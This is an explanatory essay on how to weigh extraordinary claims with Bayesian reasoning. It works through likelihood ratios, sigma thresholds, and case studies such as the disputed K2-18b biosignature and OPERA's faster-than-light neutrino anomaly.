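Suppose the argument looks very solid, so we give it only a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. Suppose also that even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. The first term is just under one in a billion. The second is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The probability of catastrophe is therefore just over one in a million, about a thousand times what the experts calculated.

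Under the same assumptions, the second term hardly affects a moderate probability but completely replaces a tiny one.

| Calculated probability | Probability after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100 |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in a million |
| 10⁻²⁰ | about 1 in a million |

The physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider, once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that such a figure is much smaller than the chance that the estimate is wrong.

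The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers which estimated that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones do. They also describe a safety argument for an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in New York. Physicists had calculated a chance below two in a billion per year that it would create a form of matter able to consume the Earth. Their argument had about 30 steps, so even one chance in 10,000 of an error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument. It treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but people would find that their own planet had survived even if most planets had not.

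Their corrected calculation gave an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year. So an argument can be flawed and still have a correct conclusion. The result also depends heavily on P(X | not-A), which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest part to estimate. To the objection that a flaw could just as easily mean the risk is lower, they reply that almost any other value is higher than one in a billion. Independent arguments for the same conclusion reduce the second term, because all of them would have to fail together.

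This floor does not apply equally to every small probability. Ord and colleagues quote Yudkowsky's remark that we could not run lotteries if we could never correctly predict probabilities below one in a million. A mistake about how a lottery works gives no particular ticket an advantage. *Pascal's Muggle* makes the general point that we can't raise the probability of every strange claim to allow for our own mistakes, because the total would soon exceed 1. A prior of 10⁻²⁰ is therefore easy to defend for one sequence of coin tosses among 10²⁰, but much harder to defend when it depends on a single argument that something cannot happen.

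Lord Kelvin had such an argument. He calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, which seemed to rule out an age of a billion years. His calculation left out the heat supplied by radioactive decay, which nobody yet knew about.

### A low prior or a closed mind?

A person with a very low prior and a person with a closed mind look the same in a single conversation, because both reject the same report. The difference appears when the evidence improves. Someone whose prior is defensible can say beforehand what evidence would bring them to even odds, and that evidence must be something that could actually turn up. Earman's pieces of a flying saucer and Jaynes's demand for an experiment that sceptics can repeat both meet this condition, but the Muggle's demand for 10¹⁰⁰ bits does not.

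An open-minded sceptic must also raise their probability for a claim when the evidence is too weak to convince them. Soal's case shows that it is reasonable to suspect a trick nobody has found yet. But if a sceptic invents a new trick after each success, and always judges it just probable enough to leave the probability of telepathy unchanged, the effect is the same as starting with a prior of zero.

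Yudkowsky describes a "permanent Muggle" who starts with a much less extreme prior, accepting without question that some claim about themselves has a probability of one in a million, perhaps because most people who make such claims are deluded. They then dismiss all evidence for it because they might be deluded too. The human mind is fallible, which is a good reason to distrust a vision of a man rising into the air. But the same mind worked out that the event had a probability of 10⁻²⁰, and a mistake in that reasoning is also far more probable than 10⁻²⁰.

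By this standard, Jaynes's prior of one in ten billion for telepathy looks too low. If there is one chance in a thousand that the scientific case against telepathy contains a serious flaw, his figure implies that telepathy would have a probability of only about one in ten million even if the case were flawed, and he would need a reason for that. His verdict on Mrs Stewart does not depend on this figure, since even with a prior of one in a million, telepathy would be a far less probable explanation of her score than error or fraud.

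## Can researchers report the strength of evidence and leave the prior to the reader?

A researcher who tests telepathy can publish the likelihood ratio of her results and let each reader multiply their own prior odds by it. She does not have to decide whether Jaynes's prior of one in ten billion is too low. A believer and a sceptic could then agree on how much evidence her experiment provided, even if they still disagreed about telepathy.

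This proposal rests on the *law of likelihood*. *Qualitative Robust Bayesianism and the Likelihood Principle* (Mayo-Wilson and Saraf, 2020) distinguishes two versions of it. In the weak version, data favour hypothesis A over hypothesis B if and only if the data are more probable under A. The strong version adds that the likelihood ratio measures how strongly the data favour A.

The statistician Richard Royall, who defended the strong version in his book *Statistical Evidence* (1997), separated three questions that people often run together: what the evidence shows, what to believe, and what to do. Fred's positive test for a rare condition shows why they need separate answers. The result favours illness over health by a factor of 999, but Fred should still believe that he is almost certainly healthy, because the condition is so rare. He should probably take the test again, because a second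 test is little trouble and a missed illness might do him serious harm. The likelihood ratio measures only the strength of the evidence. Deciding what to believe also requires a prior, and deciding what to do requires some idea of how bad each mistake would be.

Researchers often translate the ratio into words, but publishing the number is safer because the words tend to bring a prior back in. Dudbridge (2022), in *A scale of interpretation for likelihood ratios and Bayes factors*, compares four well-known scales and finds that their creators all relied on personal experience. A ratio of 15 is "strong" on the scale of the physicist Harold Jeffreys but only "positive" on another. Royall based his scale on an urn that contains either only black balls or equal numbers of black and white. Each black ball drawn and replaced doubles the ratio in favour of "all black", and he called the evidence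 "strong" after five in a row, a ratio of 32. Jeffreys called any ratio above 100 "decisive", but a ratio of 150 raises the probability of a one-in-a-million claim to only about 1 in 6,700, so a reader who starts with that prior would still think the claim very unlikely.

### How often does strong evidence mislead?

A reader who receives only a ratio may wonder how often a false claim gets one that large. For a general answer, suppose that B is true and A is false, and let S be the set of all results that would favour A over B by a factor of at least k.

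- For every result x in S, P(x | B) ≤ P(x | A) / k.
- Adding these up over the whole of S gives P(S | B) ≤ P(S | A) / k ≤ 1/k, since P(S | A) cannot exceed 1.

So evidence that favours a false claim over the truth by a factor of k turns up with probability at most 1/k. If Fred is healthy, his chance of a positive result is 1 in 1,000, which is very close to the limit of 1 in 999 for a ratio of 999.

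The limit holds even if the researcher checks the ratio after every observation and stops as soon as it reaches k. By contrast, someone who keeps adding data and recalculating an ordinary p-value will eventually get it below 0.05, even if there is no real effect.

But the researcher must choose A before seeing the data. Suppose someone draws the ten of clubs from a shuffled pack. The hypothesis that all 52 cards are tens of clubs then has a likelihood ratio of 52 over the hypothesis that the pack is normal. A normal pack produces that misleading result only once in 52 draws, as the proof requires. But every card has a matching trick pack, so a researcher who picks the hypothesis after the draw will get a ratio of 52 every time. As with the magician's die, the reader must then divide the small prior among all 52 trick packs. The reader can do this only if the researcher reveals how she chose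 the hypothesis.

### Ratios in court

Forensic scientists have a practical reason to leave the prior to the court, because deciding guilt is the court's job. *A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes* (Boonstra and Meester, 2025) quotes the guidelines of the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI), which require an expert to evaluate the findings with a likelihood ratio and report either its value or a verbal equivalent with an indication of the ratio's size. The expert must also compare at least two propositions, usually one from each party. If nobody can formulate an alternative, the expert must state that the findings cannot be evaluated.

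Boonstra and Meester apply the method to two professional bridge players. Their accusers alleged that the players laid the first card of a hand vertically or horizontally to show their partner whether they held an ace, king or queen in that suit. The card's position matched the alleged code in 83 of 85 hands. Boonstra and Meester compare a pair who follow the code 90% of the time with a pair who place their cards at random, and get a ratio above 10¹⁹. They leave the prior to the court, though they expect a ratio this large to convince anyone whose prior is not zero.

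That expectation holds only for the two hypotheses they compare. As they point out, "the players used this code" and "the positions were random" do not cover every possibility. A reader who suspected errors in the recorded positions, for instance, would need a different ratio.

The court must still find a prior, and lawyers disagree about what the presumption of innocence requires. *On Rational Jurisprudence* (Dale, 2022) discusses a case in which the Supreme Court of Connecticut rejected the use of Bayes' theorem in criminal trials. The court reasoned that the presumption of innocence would require a prior of zero, which no evidence could change. The judge Richard Posner proposed that jurors start at even odds, while Boonstra and Meester want a prior that is very small but above zero. If the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, a juror who starts at even odds ends up 99.9% sure of guilt,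 and one who starts at one in 100,000 ends up about 1% sure.

Dale rejects the Connecticut court's reasoning because a trial makes sense only if guilt is possible. But Dale also shows that Posner's rule constrains jurors very little. A juror can start with a 50% probability of guilt and still convict after any testimony, if they think that testimony is much more probable when the defendant is guilty than when the defendant is innocent. So jurors with the same prior can reach different verdicts if they disagree about the likelihoods.

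### Conclusions that hold for many priors

Besides reporting a ratio, researchers can calculate the posterior for a range of priors and show readers which conclusions hold for all of them. The table does this for two ratios.

| Reader's prior | Posterior after a ratio of 1,000 | Posterior after a ratio of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% | above 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | above 99.99% |
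| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 91% |

The larger ratio makes the claim more probable than not for all four readers, but the smaller one does so for only two. A paper that reported the smaller ratio as a discovery would therefore be relying on an unstated prior.

*Reverse-Bayes analysis* instead starts from the data and a standard of proof, and calculates the prior below which a reader should stay unconvinced. If the ratio is 1,000 and the standard is 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, the critical prior odds are 19 to 1,000, a probability of about 1.9%. Readers with a lower prior can then ask whether they have a good reason for it. Good's device of imaginary results applies the same algebra to imagined evidence.

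Robert Matthews proposed a version for clinical trials in 2001, and the biostatistician Leonhard Held has since developed the approach further. A trial usually reports an estimated effect with a 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with its data. Matthews imagines a sceptic who thinks the effect is probably close to zero and equally likely to be good or bad. If the interval runs from L to U, both above zero, the sceptic can stay unconvinced only by being at least 95% sure beforehand that the effect is no larger in either direction than

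**(U − L)² / (4 × √(U × L))**

Here "unconvinced" means that the sceptic's own 95% interval, after taking the trial into account, still includes zero.

Suppose two trials both find that a drug lowers blood pressure by 6 points. The smaller trial has an interval from 1 to 11, so the formula gives 100 / (4 × √11), or about 7.5. A sceptic can remain unconvinced if they were already 95% sure that the drug changes blood pressure by less than 7.5 points, which is a reasonable belief about many drugs. The larger trial has an interval from 4 to 8, so the formula gives 16 / (4 × √32), or about 0.7. To remain unconvinced by this trial, a sceptic must have been 95% sure that the effect was smaller than 0.7 points, and few people would have grounds for that. Both trials are statistically significant, but only the larger one should persuade a moderate sceptic.

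### What all Bayesians would agree on

These methods assume that readers who disagree about the prior can agree about the ratio. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf work out when this assumption holds in a section of their paper called "Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism". Robust Bayesians want conclusions that stay the same under many different priors, while likelihoodists accept the law of likelihood and avoid priors. The two positions are closely connected.

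A hypothesis is *simple* if it gives every possible result a definite probability, as "this coin lands heads 75% of the time" does. When readers compare two simple hypotheses, the data multiply every reader's odds by the same likelihood ratio. A *composite* hypothesis, such as "this coin is biased", covers several simple ones. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf prove that data favour one composite hypothesis over another for Bayesians with any prior only if every simple hypothesis in the first makes the data at least as probable as every simple hypothesis in the second does.

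In the discussion of Bayes factors, a coin landed heads ten times in a row. If the claim is that the coin lands heads at least 60% of the time, every bias the claim allows makes this result more likely than a fair coin does. All readers will therefore move towards the claim, though by different amounts, because the Bayes factor is only about 6 for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time but 1,024 for one that always does. If the claim is only that the coin is biased, readers may even move in opposite directions. Someone who thought that any bias was almost certainly towards tails would become more confident that the coin was fair.

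A Bayes factor averages the probability of the data over the members of a composite hypothesis A:

P(E | A) = P(A₁ | A) × P(E | A₁) + P(A₂ | A) × P(E | A₂) + …

The weights P(A₁ | A), P(A₂ | A) and so on are priors inside the hypothesis, so a researcher who publishes a single ratio for a composite hypothesis has chosen some priors for the reader. The dispute over the Bayes factors for Daryl Bem's precognition experiments involved such choices. With a coin, the researcher can easily avoid this problem by publishing the ratio for each possible bias and letting readers do their own averaging. This doesn't work when the rival hypothesis is just "something else", because nobody can list its members.

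### Signs of life on K2-18b

A claim about the distant planet K2-18b shows how much this matters. The planet is about 2.6 times as wide as the Earth and orbits a small red star. Each gas in its atmosphere absorbs light at particular wavelengths, so the planet blocks slightly more light at those wavelengths when it passes in front of the star. In April 2025, *New Constraints on DMS and DMDS in the Atmosphere of K2-18 b* (Madhusudhan, Constantinou and colleagues, 2025) reported three-sigma evidence for dimethyl sulfide (DMS), dimethyl disulfide (DMDS) or both, based on one such transit that the James Webb Space Telescope had observed in the mid-infrared. On Earth, DMS comes overwhelmingly from living things, such as marine plankton.

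The three-sigma figure came from a Bayes factor. The team compared a model atmosphere that contained methane, carbon dioxide, DMS and DMDS with one that contained only methane and carbon dioxide. The data were about 45 times as probable under the model with the sulfur gases. Variations of the analysis gave factors between 17 and 68. A reader who had given those gases a prior of 1 in 1,000 should have raised it to about 4%. The team called for more observations and for research into non-biological sources.

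A ratio of 45 is respectable, but it compares only two short lists of gases. Welbanks, Nixon and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenges of Detecting Gases in Exoplanet Atmospheres*, reproduced the result and then built 90 other models, each with methane, carbon dioxide and one hydrocarbon. All 90 improved on the model with methane and carbon dioxide alone, 59 of them by more than two sigma. The best hydrocarbon was propyne, a gas already known from Saturn and Titan, which did slightly better than DMS and DMDS together. Welbanks and colleagues argue that a figure in sigma doesn't show which models were compared, and that the data are not enough to distinguish these gases. They do not conclude that K2-18b has propyne. The spectrum is even compatible with a flat line, which would mean that the telescope had detected no gas.

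Four earlier analyses of Hubble telescope data had reported water vapour on the same planet at between 3.3 and 3.9 sigma. Webb telescope data later showed that the absorption they had attributed to water came mainly from methane, which one of the four analyses had left out of its models.

Other groups reanalysed the Webb data and found the evidence for DMS weaker still:

- Luque, Piaulet-Ghorayeb and colleagues (2025), in *Insufficient evidence for DMS and DMDS in the atmosphere of K2-18 b*, combined the mid-infrared data with earlier near-infrared data. Depending on how they processed the data, the ratio for adding DMS and DMDS ranged from about 0.7, which counts slightly against the gases, to about 16. Ethane fitted equally well. They estimate that it would take about 25 more transits to rule out a flat mid-infrared spectrum at three sigma, if the gases are there, and the telescope can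 usually observe only four a year.
- Stevenson, Lustig-Yaeger and colleagues (2025), in *K2-18b Does Not Meet The Standards of Evidence For Life*, grouped the detector's rows of pixels in eights, starting from eight different rows. One of the resulting spectra favoured DMS or DMDS, three favoured nothing, and four favoured chloroethane, which on Earth is mainly an industrial chemical. They conclude that the apparent features are most likely noise.
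- Tsai, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes*, cite an analysis of new near-infrared observations in which adding DMS gave a Bayes factor of just 1.3. Their own chemical models suggest that DMS above an ocean would come with at least comparable amounts of acetylene and carbon disulfide, which nobody has detected.

Researchers still disagree about whether the planet has an ocean. Tsai and colleagues favour a deep hydrogen atmosphere without DMS, while *A Hycean Interpretation of K2-18b Supported by Photochemical Atmospheric Compositional* (2026) argues for an ocean. An ocean would make life on K2-18b more plausible, but it would not show that the atmosphere contains DMS.

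### Unknown causes

Better data could settle whether K2-18b has DMS. The likelihood ratio for life would still be uncertain, because it depends on how probable DMS is on a planet without life. Astronomers have found DMS in a comet and in interstellar gas, as Stevenson and colleagues point out, and chemists have proposed ways for it to form in a hydrogen atmosphere. "No life" is a composite hypothesis that also includes any chemistry nobody has discovered yet, so calculating P(DMS | no life) requires a prior for that chemistry too.

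Kipping and Wright (2023), in *Deconstructing Alien Hunting*, work out what this does to any claim to have found alien life. They divide the possible causes of a strange observation into known processes, undiscovered natural processes and aliens. ("Aliens" here includes microbes.) Let R be the odds, once the data are in, that no known process was responsible. Let u be the probability that, in that case, the cause is an undiscovered natural process. The odds in favour of aliens are then

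**(1 − u) / (u + 1/R)**

More and better data can make R as large as we like, but they don't change u, because in this model data can rule out known processes but can't distinguish aliens from an undiscovered process. The odds can therefore never exceed (1 − u) / u. If u is 20%, the odds are 3.6 to 1 when R is 45, and perfect data would raise them only to 4 to 1. For the odds to exceed 10 to 1, u must be below 1 in 11, or about 9%. Kipping and Wright call this condition the "Alien Hunter's Criterion" and argue that anyone who claims to have found aliens is implicitly claiming to meet it.

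The formula resembles the limit that error and fraud place on a report, except that an independent team can make error less probable by repeating an observation, but cannot reduce u that way. Only further research into what lifeless planets can produce will help, and the results so far are not encouraging. Astronomers once thought that oxygen could build up without life only on planets outside the habitable zone, where liquid water cannot exist on the surface. They have since found several ways it could build up inside the zone. That history is a reason to set u well above 9% for a single gas such as DMS, although Kipping and Wright are right that nobody can calculate it exactly.

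Under the ENFSI standard, an expert who cannot assign a ratio should not evaluate the findings. Astronomers can do a little better by publishing a ratio against each rival they can name and stating separately what they assume about u. Readers can then replace that assumption with their own.

Some searches allow a much smaller u. Wright (2021), in *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, describes radio signals confined to an extremely narrow band of frequencies. The atoms and molecules in any gas move at different speeds, which spreads the frequencies they emit, so a signal narrower than that spread must come from technology. The argument applies to any gas, including gas in places nobody has studied. An astronomer who found such a signal would still have to rule out human transmitters, but those are a known rival that observers can test for.

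## Why do particle physicists ask for five sigma, and what happened with the faster-than-light neutrinos?

The three-sigma evidence for DMS on K2-18b would not have counted as a discovery in particle physics, where the convention is five sigma. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5σ*, reports that journals are very reluctant to print the word "discovery" for anything less. Physicists test a *null hypothesis*, usually that there is no new particle or effect, and count only one tail of the bell curve. If the null hypothesis is true, chance produces an excess of five sigma or more about once in 3.5 million experiments, and three sigma or more about once in 740.

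Those figures are p-values, so they don't measure the strength of the evidence. If measurement errors follow the bell curve, a result z sigma from the null hypothesis can favour a rival hypothesis by a factor of at most e^(z²/2). It reaches that maximum only if the rival predicted exactly the value observed. The maximum is about 90 for three sigma and 270,000 for five, so a five-sigma result can at most raise a claim with prior odds of 1 to 270,000 to even odds.

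### Bumps in histograms

*The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (Cousins, 2013) traces the five-sigma convention to the 1960s, when physicists looked for short-lived particles by sorting collisions into histograms. A new particle would show up as a bump, a few neighbouring bins with more events than expected. Physicists seldom knew in advance where to look. With so many histograms and bins, there were many opportunities for a bump to appear by chance, and later experiments failed to confirm many of the supposed particles. In 1968 the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld estimated how many opportunities there were and advised theorists to wait for nearly five sigma. He thought experimenters could publish smaller bumps but should realise that these called only for a repeat of the experiment.

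Physicists now call this the *look-elsewhere effect*. The *local* p-value is the probability that chance would produce such a bump at one particular place, and the *global* p-value is the probability that it would do so anywhere in the search. For N independent places,

**global p = 1 − (1 − local p)^N**

which is close to N × local p when that product is small. Suppose a search covers 500 places. A three-sigma bump somewhere then has a probability of 49% even if there is nothing to find. A five-sigma bump has a probability of about 1 in 7,000, which is equivalent to 3.6 sigma at a single place.

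A Bayesian makes the same correction by dividing the prior among the 500 places, as with the trick packs of cards. The likelihood ratio for "there is a particle somewhere" is then at most about 540, not 270,000.

Choosing N takes some judgement. Lyons points out that it could cover every reasonable mass for the particle, everything in the current analysis, or every analysis by anyone in the collaboration. When two teams at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, announced the Higgs boson in 2012, each gave global p-values for two ranges of mass, and the teams chose different ranges.

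### Underestimated errors and unspoken priors

Lyons also defends a high threshold because physicists can underestimate their own errors. Statistical error comes from having a limited number of events and shrinks as more are recorded. Systematic error, such as that from a badly calibrated clock, shifts every measurement the same way, so extra data may not reduce it. The sigma figure includes an estimate of systematic error, and that estimate is often partly a matter of opinion. If systematic error dominates and is twice as large as the team thought, five sigma becomes 2.5 sigma and the p-value rises by a factor of about 20,000. Lyons passes on Cousins's recommendation to calculate how much larger the systematic error would have to be to bring the result down to five sigma, and then ask whether an error of that size is plausible.

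Finally, he argues that physicists have priors even when they don't write them down. He calls this the "subconscious Bayes factor" and says it gives some sense to the maxim. A physicist who saw signs that proton collisions fail to conserve energy would want extremely strong evidence, because conservation of energy is so well established.

Past experience also supports caution, since many three-sigma and four-sigma effects disappeared when more data came in. But Lyons suggests checking whether five-sigma claims really fail less often than four-sigma ones.

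### A different threshold for each claim

All these considerations vary from one experiment to another, so Lyons thinks they also count against a single threshold. He proposes a graded scale, which makes some allowance for the look-elsewhere effect. These are some of his suggestions:

| Search | Would it be a surprise? | Look-elsewhere effect | Systematic errors a concern? | Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
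| Single top quarks | No | None | No | 3 |
| Anomaly in the muon's magnetism | Yes | None | Yes | 4 |
| Higgs boson | Somewhat | Unknown mass | Somewhat | 5 |
| Supersymmetric particles | Yes | Very large | Yes | 7 |
| Gravitational waves | No | Enormous | Yes | 7 |
| Faster-than-light neutrinos | Enormously | None | Yes | More than 8 |

The Standard Model, the established theory of elementary particles, predicted that top quarks would sometimes appear singly as well as in pairs. Failing to find single top quarks would have been much stranger than finding them, so Lyons asks for only three sigma. Gravitational waves were also expected, but a search for them has to consider signals of many shapes and frequencies, arriving at any time.

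Lyons offers the numbers to provoke discussion and doesn't derive them from explicit priors. An eight-sigma result has a maximum likelihood ratio of about 80 trillion, which is enough to overcome a prior far lower than most people would give faster-than-light neutrinos. A threshold that high makes sense only as a margin for systematic errors.

### When five sigma favours the null hypothesis

A fixed threshold also works badly as data accumulate. Lyons gives the example of an experiment that counts events, where the null hypothesis predicts one event and its rival predicts ten. If the experiment records ten events, the result is 5.2 sigma from the null hypothesis and 1.2 million times more probable under the rival. If the experiment runs ten times as long, the predictions become 10 and 100. Recording 31 events would then be 5.3 sigma from the null hypothesis, so a physicist with a five-sigma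 rule would reject that hypothesis, even though 31 events are 120 million times more probable under it than under the rival. In a case like this, physicists would probably begin to doubt both hypotheses.

Lyons's example is a simplified version of the *Jeffreys-Lindley paradox*, which usually concerns a rival that leaves the size of the effect open. Harold Jeffreys described the mathematics in the 1930s, and Dennis Lindley showed in 1957 how extreme the result could be. Let s be the uncertainty of the measurement and w the range of effect sizes that the rival allows. If w is much larger than s, Cousins gives the approximate formula

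**Bayes factor for the null hypothesis ≈ (w / s) × e^(−z²/2)**

For a five-sigma result, the second term is about 1 in 270,000. If w is 100 times s, the data favour the rival by about 2,700 to 1. If w is 10,000 times s, they favour it by only 27 to 1, and if w is a million times s, they favour the null hypothesis by almost 4 to 1. As measurements become more precise, five sigma corresponds to a smaller effect, and a rival that allows much larger effects assigns little probability to one that small.

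Cousins describes a search in the 1980s for a forbidden decay of a particle called the kaon. Earlier experiments had shown that fewer than one kaon in 10⁸ decays this way, and the new one was designed to detect rates down to about one in 10¹². Cousins gave the decay a prior probability of about 1%, with a range of possible rates up to about 10⁻⁸. By his formula, a five-sigma signal at the experiment's limit of precision would have had a Bayes factor of about 27, raising the probability from about 1% to only about 21%.

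That figure depends heavily on how he spreads the 1% over the possible rates. The formula puts most of it on rates near 10⁻⁸. If he instead treats each factor of ten between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁸ as equally probable, small rates get a much larger share. The same signal then has a Bayes factor of about 15,000, which raises the 1% to more than 99%. Cousins observes that many experimenters talk in factors of ten but doubts that this reflects what they believe. The actual experiment found no sign of the decay.

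Some statisticians think the paradox seldom matters because hardly any null hypothesis is exactly true. Cousins replies that particle physics is different because physicists take some exact values seriously, such as a photon mass of zero, and give them nonzero prior probability.

### Sixty nanoseconds early

OPERA was a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. It recorded neutrinos, particles with almost no mass that pass easily through rock, from a beam that CERN produced 730 km away. Physicists built it to catch neutrinos changing from one type to another, but they could also use it to time the neutrinos' trip from CERN.

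On 23 September 2011, the OPERA team announced that the neutrinos were arriving too early. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, had analysed 16,111 events from three years of data. Light would make the journey in about 2.4 milliseconds. The neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds sooner, so they seemed to travel about 25 parts in a million faster than light. The statistical uncertainty was 6.9 nanoseconds and the systematic uncertainty 7.4, which combine to about 10.1, giving a significance of 6.0 sigma.

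The team was careful not to announce that neutrinos travel faster than light. They wrote that they would keep looking for "possible still unknown systematic effects" and deliberately offered no theoretical interpretation. In CERN's press release, *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*, spokesperson Antonio Ereditato said that the team had found no instrumental explanation after months of checks. CERN asked for independent measurements.

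There was already strong evidence against the claim. In 1987, detectors had recorded neutrinos from a supernova about 168,000 light years away, and their speed matched that of light to within two parts in a billion. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years before the light. The supernova neutrinos had less than a thousandth of the energy of OPERA's, so both results could be right if only high-energy neutrinos travelled faster than light. But Adam and colleagues split their events into a lower-energy and a higher-energy group and found no clear difference in speed.

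Cohen and Glashow (2011) raised another difficulty within days, in *New Constraints on Neutrino Velocities*. They calculated that neutrinos moving faster than light would emit electron-positron pairs, losing about three-quarters of their energy with each emission. Few if any could reach Gran Sasso with more than 12.5 GeV (a unit of energy), yet the neutrinos whose energies OPERA had studied averaged 28 GeV. *Pair Production Constraints on Superluminal Neutrinos Revisited* (2011) describes a kind of faster-than-light model to which this argument doesn't apply.

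That autumn, CERN replaced its 10.5-microsecond proton pulses with 3-nanosecond ones. The physicists could now match each neutrino to the pulse that had produced it, and they measured the same early arrival for 20 neutrinos. This ruled out a mistake in the statistical treatment of the long pulses, but not a fault in OPERA's clock, which the team was still using.

In December they remeasured the delay in an 8.3 km optical fibre that carried the GPS time signal down to that clock. The delay was 73 nanoseconds longer than in 2006 and 2007. By mid-February 2012 they had traced the difference to a badly connected cable. Less light was getting through, so the circuit at the far end took longer to respond, the clock ran late, and the neutrinos appeared to arrive early. They also found that the clock's oscillator was running at slightly the wrong frequency, which made some neutrinos look up to 74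 nanoseconds late. After correcting both faults, the team found that the neutrinos' travel time differed from light's by 6.5 nanoseconds, which was within the uncertainties.

In March, the team at ICARUS, a neighbouring detector, published its own timing of seven neutrinos from the short pulses. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, 2012) reported a difference of 0.3 nanoseconds, with a statistical uncertainty of 4.9 and a systematic uncertainty of 9.0. It also cited an ICARUS search that found none of the electron-positron pairs Cohen and Glashow had predicted. CERN then ran a dedicated beam for two weeks in May. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2012) used improved timing equipment and reported a difference of 0.6 nanoseconds, with a statistical uncertainty of 0.4 and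 a systematic uncertainty of 3.0. By June, four detectors at Gran Sasso had measured speeds consistent with that of light.

### What six sigma left out

The six-sigma figure compared OPERA's data with only one alternative to faster-than-light travel, namely that chance and the errors on the team's list had produced the early arrival. The data could favour faster-than-light travel over that alternative by at most about 66 million to 1. At that maximum, someone who gave faster-than-light neutrinos a prior probability of one in a million and considered no other explanation would have ended up with odds of about 66 to 1 in favour.

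Suppose that one in a hundred timing measurements this complex has an unlisted fault that would make neutrinos look early by about this much. The report can then multiply the odds of the claim by at most about 100. Someone who first put those odds at one in a million should raise them to no more than about one in 10,000, and should be almost certain that the measurement was faulty. As with Mrs Stewart's card guesses, the data ruled out luck but not error. For the claim to reach even odds, the chance of an unlisted fault would have had to be as low as one in a million, and nobody could say that of a long chain of fibres, clocks and GPS receivers.

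Cousins's test would have given a useful warning. If the systematic uncertainty had been 10 nanoseconds instead of 7.4, the result would have dropped to five sigma. The fault in the fibre caused an error of 73 nanoseconds, but the team had put the uncertainty of the fibre's delay at 1 nanosecond.

A higher sigma threshold would not have helped much. With unlimited data, the statistical uncertainty would have shrunk to almost nothing, leaving the systematic uncertainty of 7.4 nanoseconds. Dividing the same 60.7 nanoseconds by 7.4 gives 8.2 sigma, so a result caused by a loose cable could have passed even the threshold of "more than 8" that Lyons later suggested.

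The seven ICARUS neutrinos mattered more than another 16,000 from OPERA would have, because ICARUS did not depend on OPERA's fibre or clock. If ICARUS had also found the neutrinos 60 nanoseconds early, physicists would still have had to suspect the GPS link between CERN and Gran Sasso, which both experiments used. Its result instead agreed with what almost everyone expected, so it needed much less support. CERN's research director, Sergio Bertolucci, said in June that the final outcome was "what we all expected deep down".

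### A W boson that is too heavy

Physicists have not yet explained a more recent anomaly with a higher sigma. In 2022, the CDF collaboration at Fermilab published a measurement of the mass of the W boson, one of the particles that carry the weak nuclear force. *Status of the W boson mass* (2025) gives it as 80,435 MeV, with an uncertainty of 9 MeV. (The MeV is a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass.) The Standard Model prediction in *Radiative corrections to the S, T, U parameters* (2025) is 80,353 MeV, with an uncertainty of 6 MeV. The two values differ by only a tenth of one percent, but that difference is about seven sigma.

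A heavier W boson is a much less extraordinary claim than a neutrino that travels faster than light, since most physicists already think the Standard Model is incomplete. CDF also passed an important check when the same calibration gave a mass for a related particle, the Z boson, that agrees with the best earlier measurement.

But other detectors have not found the W boson to be that heavy. The D0 experiment, at the same collider as CDF, measured 80,375 MeV, and ATLAS at CERN measured 80,360 MeV. *Electroweak precision tests* (2025) reports that the CMS experiment at CERN has since matched CDF's precision, and that its result agrees with the average of the measurements other than CDF's. A combination of all the measurements has a compatibility of only 0.5%, but leaving out CDF's raises it to 91%.

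The disagreement was still unresolved in 2026. Some theorists still explore the CDF value as a possible sign of new physics, as in *Global Electroweak Fit Constraints on the Two-Higgs-Doublet Model* (2026). *Electroweak physics and long-lived particles at LHCb* (2026) describes a method that separates the behaviour of the detector from the theoretical modelling, and physicists at LHCb, another CERN experiment, cite the conflict as a reason to develop it. An error in the CDF analysis now looks much more probable than a heavy W boson, although nobody has identified one.

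The error can also be in the theoretical prediction. For 25 years, the predicted magnetism of the muon, a heavy relative of the electron, did not match experiments. Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Muon Mystery. Now, Old Results Don't Add Up* (2026) reports that new calculations seem to have resolved the mismatch, but that they conflict with other experimental results.

### Does a fixed threshold apply the maxim?

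Cousins says that a single threshold violates the principle that more extraordinary claims need more extraordinary evidence. He also doubts that experienced physicists apply the threshold automatically, and thinks they informally weigh their priors and the consequences of a mistake.

For the searches of the 1960s, five sigma was a reasonable way to apply the maxim. In a search of 500 places, it corresponds to a likelihood ratio of at most about 540, which suits a claim with a prior of around one in a few hundred. Physicists who use five sigma for every claim have replaced the maxim with a rule made for one kind of claim. That rule is too strict for single top quarks and was far too lenient for OPERA's neutrinos.

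Lyons's graded scale reintroduces the prior, but it still measures evidence in sigma, which accounts only for errors the team has thought of. He also considers dropping the threshold and publishing local and global p-values instead, though he suspects physicists will still want a rule for what counts as a discovery.

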